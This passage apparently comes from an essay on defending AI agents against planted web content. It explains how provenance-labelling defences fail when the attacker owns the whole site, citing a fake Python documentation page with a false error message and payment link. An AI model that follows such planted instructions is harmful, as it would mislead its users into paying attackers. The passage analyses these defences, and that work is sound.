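A planted page on the attacker's own site is even harder to defend against. Prismata's labels distinguish a site's developer from its visitors, and Villa and Tan assume that the developer is honest. On the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, the attacker was the developer, so the false error message and the payment link would count as the site's own content. Nikolić and colleagues make the same assumption, and suggest using their method on a list of trusted sites and ordinary filters on unknown pages. Many of the pages that the pharmacist's agent finds about a drug released this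 spring may be unknown.
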